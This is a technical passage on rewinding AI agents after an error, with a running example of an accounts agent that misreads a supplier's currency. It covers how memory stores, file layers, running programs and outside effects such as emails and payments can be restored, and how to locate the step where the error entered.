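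If the company only wants a correct payment plan, it can start three branches from step 11 and compare each plan with the contract. With a 30 per cent error rate, all three would have the wrong currency 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). The person or program choosing a plan has to check the currency, because a plan in US dollars can otherwise look just as good.

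## Rewinding long-term memory

The agent saved "this supplier bills in US dollars" to long-term memory at step 13, and choosing a branch with the right currency doesn't remove it. Suppose that session took place on 2 March, and on 1 April the agent starts a new session with an empty conversation, looks up the supplier and retrieves the entry. The contract isn't in the new context, so nothing there contradicts the entry. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, the guide to a service that stores memories for agents, warns that an agent may act on false stored information in future sessions.

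### What a session rewind leaves in place

In Google's ADK, the prefix on a stored value's name determines who can read it. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that a rewind restores only the values and files that belong to the session itself. What happens to the wrong currency therefore depends on the name the agent used at step 13:

| Name of the stored value | Who can read it | After a rewind |
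|---|---|---|
| `supplier_currency` | This session | Back to its earlier value |
| `user:supplier_currency` | All of this user's sessions | Still US dollars |
| `app:supplier_currency` | Every user of the application | Still US dollars |

Later sessions can't read a value with no prefix, so it does no lasting harm but is also useless as long-term memory.

Like Claude Code, ADK can only go back to the start of a user request, so the accounts agent would again lose its eleven good steps. ADK doesn't use a single transaction to restore the values and files and log the rewind, so a crash partway through could leave them inconsistent with each other. Google advises against rewinding a session that is still active.

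A separate TypeScript framework, made by IQAI, does restore `user:` and `app:` values. Restoring them would remove the wrong currency, but it could also overwrite later changes made by other sessions. With an `app:` value, one user's rewind would change what every other user's agent reads.

### Reverting one entry or restoring the whole store

Google Cloud's Memory Bank, previously part of Vertex AI, keeps a separate history for each memory. A model extracts facts from conversations and merges them with existing memories. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, each time a memory changes, the service saves a read-only copy, called a revision, along with the extracted facts as they were before the merge. A developer can roll back a single memory by giving the ID of an earlier revision.

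If step 13 created a new memory, that memory has no earlier revision, so the developer has to delete it. If the service merged the wrong currency into an existing memory about the supplier, the developer can restore the revision from before the merge, but that also removes anything correct that the service merged into the same memory later.

The service can also delete a memory that new information seems to contradict. Suppose the misreading had led it to delete a correct entry, "bills in Canadian dollars". Revisions last 365 days by default, but those of a deleted memory are available for only 48 hours, so by 1 April nobody could recover the entry. Developers can label each revision with its source, such as a session ID, which makes it easier to find what a bad session changed, but the documented filter works on only one memory at a time.

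The alternative is to restore the whole store to its state before step 13. Suppose two other sessions wrote to it during March:

| Entry on 1 April | Revert only the wrong entry | Restore the whole store |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March: "This supplier bills in US dollars" | Removed | Removed |
| 10 March: the supplier's new bank account | Kept | Lost |
| 31 March: a summary stating that all foreign suppliers bill in US dollars | Kept, still wrong | Removed |

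Restoring the whole store gives the agent a consistent set of entries, but the agent would then pay the supplier's old bank account. Reverting just one entry keeps the new account but also leaves the false summary. A harness that logs every memory write could do better by starting from the state before step 13 and reapplying the later writes that didn't rely on the wrong entry, provided it can identify them.

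### When a fact was true and when the agent recorded it

A memory entry can have two kinds of date. *Valid time* is the period when the fact was true in the world, and *transaction time* is the period when the store held it as current. Suppose someone corrects the currency on 1 April:

| Entry | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier bills in US dollars | Never true | 2 March to 1 April |
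| Supplier bills in Canadian dollars | From 1 January | From 1 April |

A rewind selects records by transaction time. Restoring the store to its state on 2 March removes everything recorded after that date, including a note written on 20 March about a January invoice.

If the supplier really had switched from US to Canadian dollars on 1 April, the old entry would have been true until 31 March. The agent might need it to check a February invoice, so the harness should keep it and add an end date. Keeping the misreading with an end date would be a mistake, because the store would then show that paying in US dollars had been right in March.

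Some memory systems keep enough information to make this distinction. Ding and colleagues describe Engram, which stores both times for each fact and can answer a query as of an earlier date. When facts conflict, it keeps the old one but marks it as invalid. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that Zep also invalidates contradicted facts instead of deleting them.

### Summaries, indexes and copies

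The false summary of 31 March is typical, because agents often write new memories from old ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had a small model summarize 128 sessions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations between two people. For each session, the model was also given the three most similar earlier memories. It wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages, and each message had an average of 58 memories derived from it, directly or through other memories.

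That figure counts every memory the model wrote while the message, or something derived from it, was in its context. The message probably had no effect on many of those memories. When Ameur and colleagues planted invented secrets such as door codes in 35 messages, the exact secret appeared in a later memory in 14 cases, and at least its topic appeared in 22. Removing every memory that could contain an error therefore discards many sound ones. A narrower rule linked each memory only to the three most similar items in the context. It reduced the average from 58 memories to 2.5 but missed memories that revealed the topics of three secrets.

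Ameur and colleagues studied privacy, but the same choice arises when a harness traces a wrong currency. They found two ways to reduce the loss. The first is to have the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. In a test with a larger model, removing a random 1 per cent of messages and everything derived from them lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, from 27.8 to 13.8 per cent. Rewriting raised it to 27.9 per cent. The test excluded questions whose evidence had been removed. The second way is to write each memory from only four messages, without showing the model earlier memories. Removing 1 per cent of messages then removed 3.8 per cent of the memories instead of 73 per cent.

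While the harness rewrites the affected memories, the agent may still be using the old ones. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, therefore withdraw first and repair afterwards:

1. The system withdraws the wrong entry and everything derived from it.
2. It rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and the corrected entry.
3. It returns a rebuilt item to use only if the item passes a set of checks and any repaired items it depends on have passed too.

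In tests, six memory systems without MemoRepair's procedure left 70 to 94 per cent of the affected items in use after a source changed. MemoRepair left none, which its design guarantees as long as it has a complete record of which items were derived from which. When 1 per cent of the links in that record were missing, 17.7 per cent of the affected items stayed in use, since one missing link can hide everything derived further along. After corrections, MemoRepair returned only 45 per cent of the repairable items to use in one benchmark and 33 per cent in the other.

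Complete links are hard to get. A harness could ask the model to cite its sources for each memory, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that these citations are often incomplete. When the cited sources didn't support a memory, the earlier history did in about 60 per cent of cases. Logging everything in the context when the model writes a memory is safer, but it produces the long lists of suspects described above.

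Even a complete list of links doesn't cover every trace of a fact. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the entries that disclosed certain facts, along with everything derived from them, and could still recover 85 to 99 per cent of the facts from other entries. Those facts had plenty of independent evidence. A misreading usually has less, though a record of an earlier payment in US dollars could still allow an agent to recover it.

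The harness also has to update the search index. Agents usually find memories by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the harness restores the text but not the index, a search can match an entry that no longer exists or miss one that has come back. Old messages can also reintroduce a deleted memory. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory library, keeps raw messages in a second database and shows the last ten to the model when it writes new memories. After someone had removed the wrong currency from the main store, the model could extract it again from those messages.

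Other agents may hold copies too. Ding and colleagues note that errors can spread through shared memory faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the shared store. If a purchasing agent had read the accounts agent's entry and saved its own plan to buy US dollars for the supplier, restoring the accounts agent's memory wouldn't change that plan. The harness could find the plan only if it had logged who read the entry as well as who wrote it. Memory Bank limits the spread by keeping a separate collection for each scope, such as one user of one agent, but this also stops agents from sharing correct entries.

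### How ChronoMem restores a store

Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and none of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had gone wrong. Su and colleagues designed ChronoMem and a test for it to help fill that gap. ChronoMem runs on ADK and restores a user's entire long-term memory, which ADK's own rewind does not change.

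Whenever the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem adds the change to an event log and saves a full snapshot of the memory as a new version. It also writes a short description of the change and moves a pointer, HEAD, to the new version. The agent can read only the version at HEAD.

A user can undo changes by giving a version number or by asking in plain language, for example "go back to before you saved the supplier's currency". ChronoMem compares such a request with the descriptions, not the snapshots. It runs a keyword search and an embedding search, then combines the two rankings:

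score = 1/(k₀ + r₁) + 1/(k₀ + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are a version's positions in the two lists, and k₀ is a constant, usually 60. A version in second place on both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323, which narrowly beats one in first and fourth place (1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320). A separate ranking model then reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one:

1. It loads that version's snapshot.
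2. It replaces the current memory with the snapshot.
3. It moves HEAD to that version.
4. It deletes all later versions.
5. It updates the external search index, if there is one.

The first four steps form one database transaction, so a crash leaves either the old memory or the restored one. The index update runs afterwards and may fail, but ChronoMem can safely repeat it. Until it succeeds, the index can still contain entries from the deleted versions.

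Besides destroying evidence, deleting the later versions prevents the user from reversing a rewind that went too far. The event log might still contain the lost writes, but Su and colleagues don't describe a way to rebuild versions from it. They list branching histories as future work. Kumiho, a system covered in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), avoids the problem by keeping every revision and moving a tag to show which one is active.

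### Answering as if later events had not happened

Su and colleagues tested whether an agent can behave as if it had never seen the information it is supposed to forget. The agent took in a whole history from LoCoMo or from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that supplies information in stages. It then received an undo request and had to answer questions from the restored state. The requests used templates such as "undo the update about" a given fact, or paraphrases of them, and contained no version numbers or dates.

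The table gives the range across three models. "Retrieval alone" means that the agent searched its unrestored memory for relevant passages.

| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later facts | 1–3% | 0–1% |
| Same instruction, with the full history in the prompt | 14–21% | 15–25% |
| Retrieval alone | 19–29% | 31–36% |
| ChronoMem | 31–39% | 45–55% |

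ChronoMem did best with every model. The instruction scored very low on its own but much higher with the full history in the prompt, so without that history the models probably lacked the information they needed to answer. The low scores may therefore be weak evidence about whether models can ignore later facts. All three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may follow such an instruction more reliably.

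Finding the right version was much harder than restoring it. These are the results on LoCoMo:

| Search method | Right version ranked first | Right version in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 9.3% | 22.3% |
| Embeddings | 8.7% | 23.6% |
| Both combined | 12.0% | 28.1% |
| Both, then reordered by the ranking model | 20.5% | 38.9% |

On MemoryAgentBench, ChronoMem ranked the right version first in 33.4 per cent of cases according to the paper's table, but 39.4 per cent according to its text. Even at the higher figure, it restored the wrong version about three times in five.

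The answers were better than these figures might suggest because a fact usually stays in memory for many versions, so a neighbouring version often gives the same answer. A neighbouring version is little help in removing an error, because a version one write too late still contains the wrong currency, and restoring one that is much too early loses good entries. Su and colleagues planned to check whether answers relied on later facts, but reported no figures for this. They also didn't report a run in which ChronoMem received the correct version number, which would have shown how much of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong version.

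Restoring a version by number is an ordinary database operation, so mistakes are more likely in choosing the version. The accounts agent's harness may be able to look up the right version without a search. Event 27 in the session's log records the memory write, so if each memory version stores the number of the event that created it, the harness can find the version just before that write. It then needs a plain-language search only when nobody knows which write introduced the error.

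## Files and outside services that must match the restored state

Restoring the right memory version removes the entry from step 13, but the spreadsheet from step 20 is still in the workspace, and the supplier still has the email from step 31.

### When only part of the state goes back

If the harness rewinds only the context, the accounts agent may read the contract correctly this time, then find a spreadsheet it has no record of making. It could reasonably assume a colleague made it and trust the currency listed there over its own reading. If the harness rewinds only the files, the agent at step 48 may report that the plan is ready, although the spreadsheet no longer exists.

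Running programs can also fail to match the restored state. Agents often keep a program open between steps, such as a Python session that holds data in memory. If the agent set a variable to "USD" in that session at step 20, rewinding the context and files to an earlier step leaves the variable unchanged, and the next calculation that uses it will be in US dollars. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset their files with Git, which doesn't affect running programs. To return a program to its earlier state, these agents have to restart it and repeat every action up to that point.

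*Planarian* describes a system that restores the files, the running programs and some outside data, but does not rewind the agent's context. Instead, the system appends a message describing the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. The agent then has a description of its current files, but its context still contains the wrong currency.

### Saving files in layers

Copying the whole workspace at every step would be wasteful, because most steps change very little. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues recorded, an average step changed about 0.005 per cent of the stored file data and 12 per cent of the memory that programs were using.

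*Copy-on-write* storage saves only the changes. In DeltaBox's version, the files sit in a stack of layers, and programs can write only to the top one. To save the current state, the system freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. When the agent next edits a file from a frozen layer, the system copies the affected part to the top layer and changes the copy. The frozen version stays as it was:

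```
end of step 11:     base | A          A: files saved so far
end of step 20:     base | A | B      B: the new spreadsheet
after the rewind:   base | A | C      C: new and empty
```

The rewind replaces one list of layers with another. It copies no files, so it takes the same time however far back the agent goes. Layer B can stay on disk in case someone wants to examine the old spreadsheet. The standard Linux software for layered files fixes the list when it starts, and changing the list requires closing every open file first. Dong and colleagues modified it so that it can switch layers in about 0.2 milliseconds while programs are running.

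The harness also has to know which layers belong to which point in the log. Each saved state in *Planarian* has a record with the locations of the file snapshot and the saved programs, and the position reached in the sequence of requests to outside services. If any part fails to save, the system doesn't treat the record as a valid restore point. An accounts harness could add the event number to each record and use it to find the files that match, for example, event 23.

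Both systems save only between tool calls, when no program is halfway through writing a file. They restore the files before letting the programs run again.

### Saving running programs, and what it costs

Planarian saves programs with CRIU, an open-source tool that writes a program's memory and its list of open files to disk. CRIU can skip blocks of memory that haven't changed since the last save, using marks kept by the operating system. But after a restore, every block is marked as changed, so the next save includes all of them. Planarian avoids this by clearing the marks just before the restored program resumes. With 8 GB in memory, this made the first save after a rollback 11 times faster.

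DeltaBox also makes a CRIU copy, but mainly relies on a paused clone of the program. The clone shares memory with the running program until one of them changes it, so creating it takes little time or memory. DeltaBox restores the program by cloning the paused clone. Paused clones accumulate, and without limits, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can therefore discard some clones and use the CRIU copies instead, which take about 9 milliseconds to restore rather than 2.

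Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with several alternatives, including two systems that save a whole virtual machine:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms, while waiting for the model | 2 ms |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| Copy the files and repeat the agent's actions | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |

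The agents in this test looked for fixes to software bugs by trying many alternatives, with an average of 26 saves and 28 restores per run. Saving and restoring took 1 to 2 per cent of the running time with DeltaBox and 39 to 51 per cent with the two virtual-machine systems.

For a single rewind, the difference between 2 milliseconds and half a second hardly matters, since redoing steps 12 to 48 takes about 100 seconds. Slow saving adds more time, because the harness has to save at every step to be able to return to any of them. At E2B's speed, 48 saves would add about 51 seconds to a run whose model calls take about 130 seconds.

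The 1 per cent overhead in *Planarian*, against 20 per cent for full copies, comes from nine system-administration tasks. The tests replayed recorded tool calls and saved the state after each one. Much of the saving happened while the agent waited for the model, so the overhead depends on how long those waits are, and faster models would shorten them. On 16 software configuration tasks, the overhead was under 3 per cent for Planarian and 59 per cent for full copies. In a search with two model calls per step, full copies made the run only 9 per cent slower than Planarian did.

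There is also some evidence that going back improves results. An agent that could use Planarian to return to earlier states scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't in a Mario game, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of this gain may have come from the timing of the game, because scores also rose when the system saved states but didn't let the agent return to them.

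Planarian restores only the files and programs inside a container, and DeltaBox restores only a managed task folder and the programs working on it. If the accounts agent had saved its spreadsheet to the company's shared drive, neither system would restore it.

### Output that a system can't take back

Researchers on crash recovery studied external effects long before language models. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before a system sends output to such a device, it must ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Otherwise, it could restart in a different state with no record of output the outside world had already received. This is called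 the *output commit* problem.

Strom and Yemini described one solution in a patent they filed in 1985, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*. Their system saves time by letting programs on several computers exchange messages before it has logged them. It tracks which earlier messages each new one depends on, and holds output to a printer until it has logged every message that the output depends on.

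By this standard, the accounts agent's email was safe to send. The harness had logged every event through event 62, the decision to send it, so it could have recovered the state after any crash. The state was wrong, but output commit guarantees only that the system can recover a state. Elnozahy and colleagues' survey covers only failures in which a program stops, not those in which it continues with wrong results. The guarantee also doesn't cover a deliberate rewind, because the harness abandons a state it could have recovered.

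Strom and Yemini also assumed that a program given the same inputs in the same order would do the same thing. This made repeated messages easy to handle, because a restarted program would send the same message with the same sequence number, and the receiver would recognize the number and discard the copy. But an agent that re-executes a step may write a different request, because the model's output varies.

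### A payment made twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen as a result. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference number and submits the payment, which the bank carries out. A receipt service then returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint just before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid and submits the payment again with a new reference number. The bank detects duplicates by reference number, and it hasn't seen this one before, so it sends another $500.

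They tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 restored runs made a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint did. The set-up made the duplicates almost certain, because two random reference numbers practically never match. So the experiment shows that a duplicate check fails if the model writes the reference number, but it doesn't measure how often real agents pay twice.

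Zheng and colleagues also looked for related problems in 12 agent frameworks and found reports for all of them, at least 45 in total. Users of CrewAI reported that a group of agents ran twice and resent its emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after retries. Not all the problems involved a restore. In Claude Code, for example, a tool ran again after the user had approved it. The reports suggest that agents often repeat actions, but they are weaker evidence that rewinding is the usual cause.

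### Recognizing a repeated request

The simplest remedy is for the harness, rather than the model, to create the reference number and store it where a rewind can't remove it. The bank then recognizes the repeated request and returns its original response. Creating the number before the checkpoint would also have prevented Bob's second payment, but a harness can't know in advance which checkpoint someone will return to.

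The harness also needs a way to tell that two requests are for the same payment. Suppose the accounts agent pays the supplier's January instalment, and someone then rewinds it to step 11. The harness could create the reference in several ways:

| Reference based on | Result after the rewind |
|---|---|
| A random number from the model | The bank sees a new payment and pays twice |
| The step number | Works only if the agent reaches the payment at the same step |
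| The recipient and amount | Blocks February's instalment if it is for the same amount, and misses a duplicate if the amount changes |
| The company's own label, "January instalment" | Works, if someone has defined the labels and the agent picks the right one |

Even the last method doesn't settle what to do if the first payment was wrong. If the agent paid 6,000 US dollars and then tries to pay 6,000 Canadian dollars under the same reference, the bank should not repeat its old answer. The company needs a refund of the difference, which is a separate action with its own reference. Many services, including most email services, don't check for repeated references.

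For such cases, Zheng and colleagues propose a record of effects. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call, with the tool, its arguments and the branch it came from. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the logged ones. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that reflect the call's purpose, such as the recipient and amount. If the purpose matched, the program would return the old result without running the tool. If it differed, the program would block the call, show the agent the earlier one and require it to start an explicit new branch.

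This could have helped the accounts agent. On the new branch, the agent would try to email the supplier a different yearly total, and the program would stop it and show it the email from step 31. The agent could then send a correction that mentions the earlier email. But if the small model mistook the new email for a repeat, the program would return the old confirmation, and the supplier would never get the right total. Zheng and colleagues haven't built the program, so nobody knows how often the model would make that mistake.

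### What the record has to contain

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) works out what such a record needs. In its main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase, and authorizes a payment to supplier R. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at supplier L. If the harness checks only the restored workspace, it finds the reserved budget but no record of the approval or the payment authorization. It may then ask the school for the same approval again, or let the agent pay L as well.

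Write r for reserving the budget, a for the approval, p with a subscript for a payment, and s for the shipment. The school's rules allow two complete sequences:

r a p_L s  or  r a p_R s

The record already contains r a p_R. Paying L would extend it to r a p_R p_L, which is not the beginning of either sequence, so the harness must refuse the payment. The restored branch also contains a call for approval, but this refers to the approval the school has already given, so the harness reuses it and adds nothing to the record.

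To make such decisions correctly in every case, the record has to contain four kinds of information:

- the structure of the task and the results it still has to be able to reach
- which calls refer to the same action
- what the harness has already authorized, and how far each branch has got
- which rules apply to a call that is in progress when the rewind happens

Zheng and colleagues proved that all four are necessary. For each one, they constructed two records that look the same without it but require different decisions.

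Besides listing every call and authorization, the harness has to record which action each one belongs to. Suppose the list has one authorization for "approve laptop purchase", and a restored branch makes a call with the same words. The harness should reuse the authorization if the call is for the same purchase, but request a new one if the school has since asked for a second laptop. The wording is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A bare event log also lacks these links, unless the harness gives each action its own identifier and copies the identifiers to the restored branch.

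The in-progress calls matter because a payment can go through while the harness is still checking the rewind, which makes the check out of date. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the harness rereads the record just before making the change and starts over if anything has happened in the meantime.

The program that rejected the merge of the two release plans also checks rewinds. It repeatedly removes any permitted sequence of actions that would make a required result impossible at some point, until there are no more to remove. A request fails if no sequence is left. It also fails if it drops a result the task still requires, such as the option of buying from L, unless the school has agreed to give up that result.

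In tests with up to 128 possible results, the checker took at most 53 milliseconds. Calls that can happen in any order are harder to check because the number of orders grows very quickly. Six such calls have 720 orders, which took about 50 milliseconds to check, while ten have more than 3.6 million. The tests measured the checker, not agents doing real work. The guarantee also depends on every tool call going through the harness and on someone having registered which actions are the same. In *ACRFence*, a small model was supposed to make that judgement.

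### Holding output back

A harness can also avoid an external effect by delaying the action that causes it. If the mail tool had held the accounts agent's email in an outbox, the harness could have deleted it when the error was found at step 48, 17 steps later. At 2.7 seconds per model call, 17 steps take about 46 seconds plus the time for the tools, so a delay of a few minutes would probably have been enough, though not if an auditor had found the error a month later.

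The tool has to report that the email is still waiting to be sent. Otherwise the agent may plan around a reply that can't arrive yet. Some tasks can't proceed without the reply, so the harness has to send the email before anyone knows whether it is correct.

*Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* includes a compromise for receivers that can undo their own work. The sender sends a database a request early, and the database starts on it but waits for a final signal before making the result permanent. If the request turns out to depend on a lost message, the sender tells the database to cancel. This usually saves time but wastes some work in the rare case of a cancellation. A draft payment that the bank holds until someone confirms it works similarly, but few services that an agent uses offer this for every action.

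### Undoing changes in an outside service

Once an effect is out, the remaining option is a compensating action. *Planarian* automates this for databases. Suppose the accounts agent had also changed the supplier's currency from CAD to USD in the company's database. A program between the agent and the database, called a proxy, would have turned that one request into three:

1. Copy the supplier's old row, with "CAD" in it, to a separate table.
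2. Make the agent's change.
3. Record which rows the change affected.

The three run as a single transaction, so a crash can't leave the change in place without the information needed to undo it. During a rollback, the proxy writes the old row back, restores rows the agent deleted, and deletes rows the agent added.

The proxy undoes changes in reverse order. If the agent changes the currency from CAD to USD and later from USD to EUR, the proxy stores "CAD" for the first change and "USD" for the second. Undoing the second change first restores the row to CAD, whereas undoing them in the original order would leave it at USD.

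In a test with 50 database tasks, saving after every request and rolling back both the files and the database added 3 per cent to the total time. Each database request took about 1.3 times as long, but the requests were short compared with the model calls.

The method assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, which is often false in a company's accounts department. If a colleague updated the supplier's bank account after the agent changed the currency, writing the old row back would correct the currency but also restore the old bank account. It also wouldn't reverse actions by programs that had read the row in the meantime, such as buying US dollars for the next payment.

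Two branches can have separate copies of the files, but they share one outside database, so undoing a change for one would alter the data for the other. Planarian therefore doesn't let a forked agent use the proxy unless the database can create its own branches, as Neon and Dolt can.

The prototype supports only database requests in SQL, the standard database language, and the proxy rejects any request that it can't undo. This is the safest rule, but it would have prevented the accounts agent from emailing the supplier even if the currency was right. Dong and colleagues leave such effects to the outside services or to the developer. After a restore, DeltaBox repeats harmless requests, such as package downloads, but doesn't undo anything on remote services.

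For the email, the harness has to find event 62 in the abandoned suffix and report it to the agent so the agent can send a correction. If the supplier has already used the first total in its own budget, someone there will have to correct the budget too.

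## Choosing the point to return to and what to carry back

The invoice at step 48 shows that the accounts agent went wrong earlier, but not at which step. Before rewinding the agent, a person or program has to find where the error began and decide what the agent should still know when it restarts.

### Errors usually enter early

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 88 of the runs, the agents had to answer questions that required tools such as web search. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. These included the origin (the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure) and the symptom (the step at which the system gave its wrong answer or the run ended).

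In the 88 question-answering runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run. The accounts agent's error enters slightly later, a quarter of the way to step 48. The gap is large partly because the symptom, by definition, can't come before the final answer or the end of the run. It shows how long errors lasted, not how soon someone could have noticed them. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. For the accounts agent, the contract clause is this kind of evidence.

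Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had reached shared state that a local restore doesn't cover.

These counts are judgements from reading the runs, and Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any agents. A rewind might still have helped in some of the 56, since a second attempt can produce a different plan. It would not have helped where the brief was wrong from the start, because every checkpoint would have contained the fault. No human checked Claude's annotations, but people had earlier marked a decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, and the origin Claude identified was within one step of it in 52. All the tasks ran in closed test environments, so the results don't cover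 external effects.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, using labels that two people reviewed and finalized. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of the error by about step 16. So by the time the error is visible in a typical failed run, an agent that only works forwards can no longer recover, but a harness that still has the early checkpoints can go back to one of them.

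Early errors are also the hardest to locate. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to find the decisive step in a failed coding run. Its accuracy was 19 to 26 per cent when the error came in the first fifth of the run and 54 to 57 per cent when it came near the middle. Of the wrong guesses, 81 per cent were too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. Guessing too late does more harm than guessing too early. If the accounts agent goes back to the start of step 5, it has to repeat seven good steps, but if it goes back to the start of step 20, it keeps the wrong currency.

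### Searching by halving

The `git bisect` command finds the commit that introduced a bug. A developer names one good version and one bad version, and Git picks a version about halfway between them to test. Each result halves the range left to search.

The same search works on checkpoints. A run of 48 steps has 48 places where the error could have entered, and six tests are enough because 2⁶ is 64. Suppose each test checks whether the agent's context contains a false statement about the currency:

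| Test | State tested | Result | Where the error can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 24 | Fails | Steps 1 to 24 |
| 2 | After step 12 | Fails | Steps 1 to 12 |
| 3 | After step 6 | Passes | Steps 7 to 12 |
| 4 | After step 9 | Passes | Steps 10 to 12 |
| 5 | After step 10 | Passes | Step 11 or 12 |
| 6 | After step 11 | Passes | Step 12 |

This search works only if every state before the error passes and every state after it fails. Suppose the test checks the currency in the spreadsheet instead. No spreadsheet exists before step 20, so all the earlier states pass and the search ends at step 20. Rewinding to just before step 20 would leave the wrong note in the agent's context.

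The search can also go wrong if the error disappears for a while. If the agent deletes the spreadsheet at step 22 and builds a new one at step 26, the state after step 24 passes the spreadsheet test. The search then moves to the second half of the run and ends at step 26. Git's article on bisecting warns that a history can contain more than one "first bad commit". In 26 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, so it makes sense to test the run again after fixing one error.

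A test of whether the agent completed its task may miss the error. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had agents continue from points just after an error. In one group of tasks, with simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own tests, but the original error remained in 40 of them. In some cases that error was a duplicate payment.

Halving saves little time for the accounts agent, because a program can search all 97 events for "US dollars" almost instantly. It helps more when each test is slow, such as when the harness has to restore the files and run a long set of software tests.

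### Testing a checkpoint by continuing from it

If nobody can write a test for the state, the harness can let the agent continue from a checkpoint and see whether it succeeds, though the result then depends partly on chance. Suppose the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time from a sound state and never from a state that contains the error. Four of the six states tested in the search above are sound. With one continuation per test, the chance that all four pass is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so about three searches in four would end at the wrong step. If the harness instead runs up to four continuations per test and accepts a state when any of them succeeds, the chance of finding step 12 rises to about 97 per cent. This takes up to 24 continuations instead of six.

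Real runs are less clear-cut. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 failed runs of a coding agent that used the model Qwen3.6-27B. They defined V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ, its history up to the end of step t. The loss at step t is then

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

They ran eight continuations from every fifth or tenth step, used binary search wherever the success rate fell sharply, and then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, including about 55 to check steps that AI judges had named.

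In 17 of the runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance of success fell over several steps, so there was no single step to find. In simulations based on the measured values, even the full procedure found the step with the largest loss only 28 per cent of the time, and came within three steps of it 47 per cent of the time.

Asking a model to read the run is much cheaper, but the models rarely identified these steps. Four OpenAI models gave 188 answers about where the failed runs first went wrong, and only 7 named the step with the largest loss. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator had trouble too. Of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels, 5 did not lower the agent's chance of success. Those labels may still be right, because an agent can make a real mistake that it would usually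 correct later. The accounts agent's error is easier to judge than a poor debugging strategy, because a reader can compare the note with the contract.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first change to the code, usually at a step where the agent was only reading. A harness that takes a checkpoint only when files change can't return to these steps unless it also keeps an event log.

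### The latest checkpoint without the cause

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, propose returning to the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent:

r* = max {i : checkpoint i does not contain the cause}

Here checkpoint i is the state just before step i. Any later checkpoint would keep the cause, and an earlier one would discard good work. If the harness had saved the accounts agent's state only after every tenth step, the rule would choose the state after step 10.

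The result depends on the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Checkpoint chosen | What remains wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| The email gives the wrong total | Before step 31 | Context, notes, memory and spreadsheet |
| The spreadsheet uses the wrong currency | Before step 20 | Context, notes and memory |
| The notes give the wrong currency | Before step 12 | Nothing |

The misreading caused both the email and the spreadsheet, so rewinding to just before either one restores a state that still contains the misreading.

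Even when the agent restarts from the right checkpoint, the model can overlook the currency clause again, so the agent also needs to carry back information from the failed attempt.

### Rollback-Induced Reflection

Yu and colleagues' method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, uses the same language model that runs the agent to make the recovery decisions:

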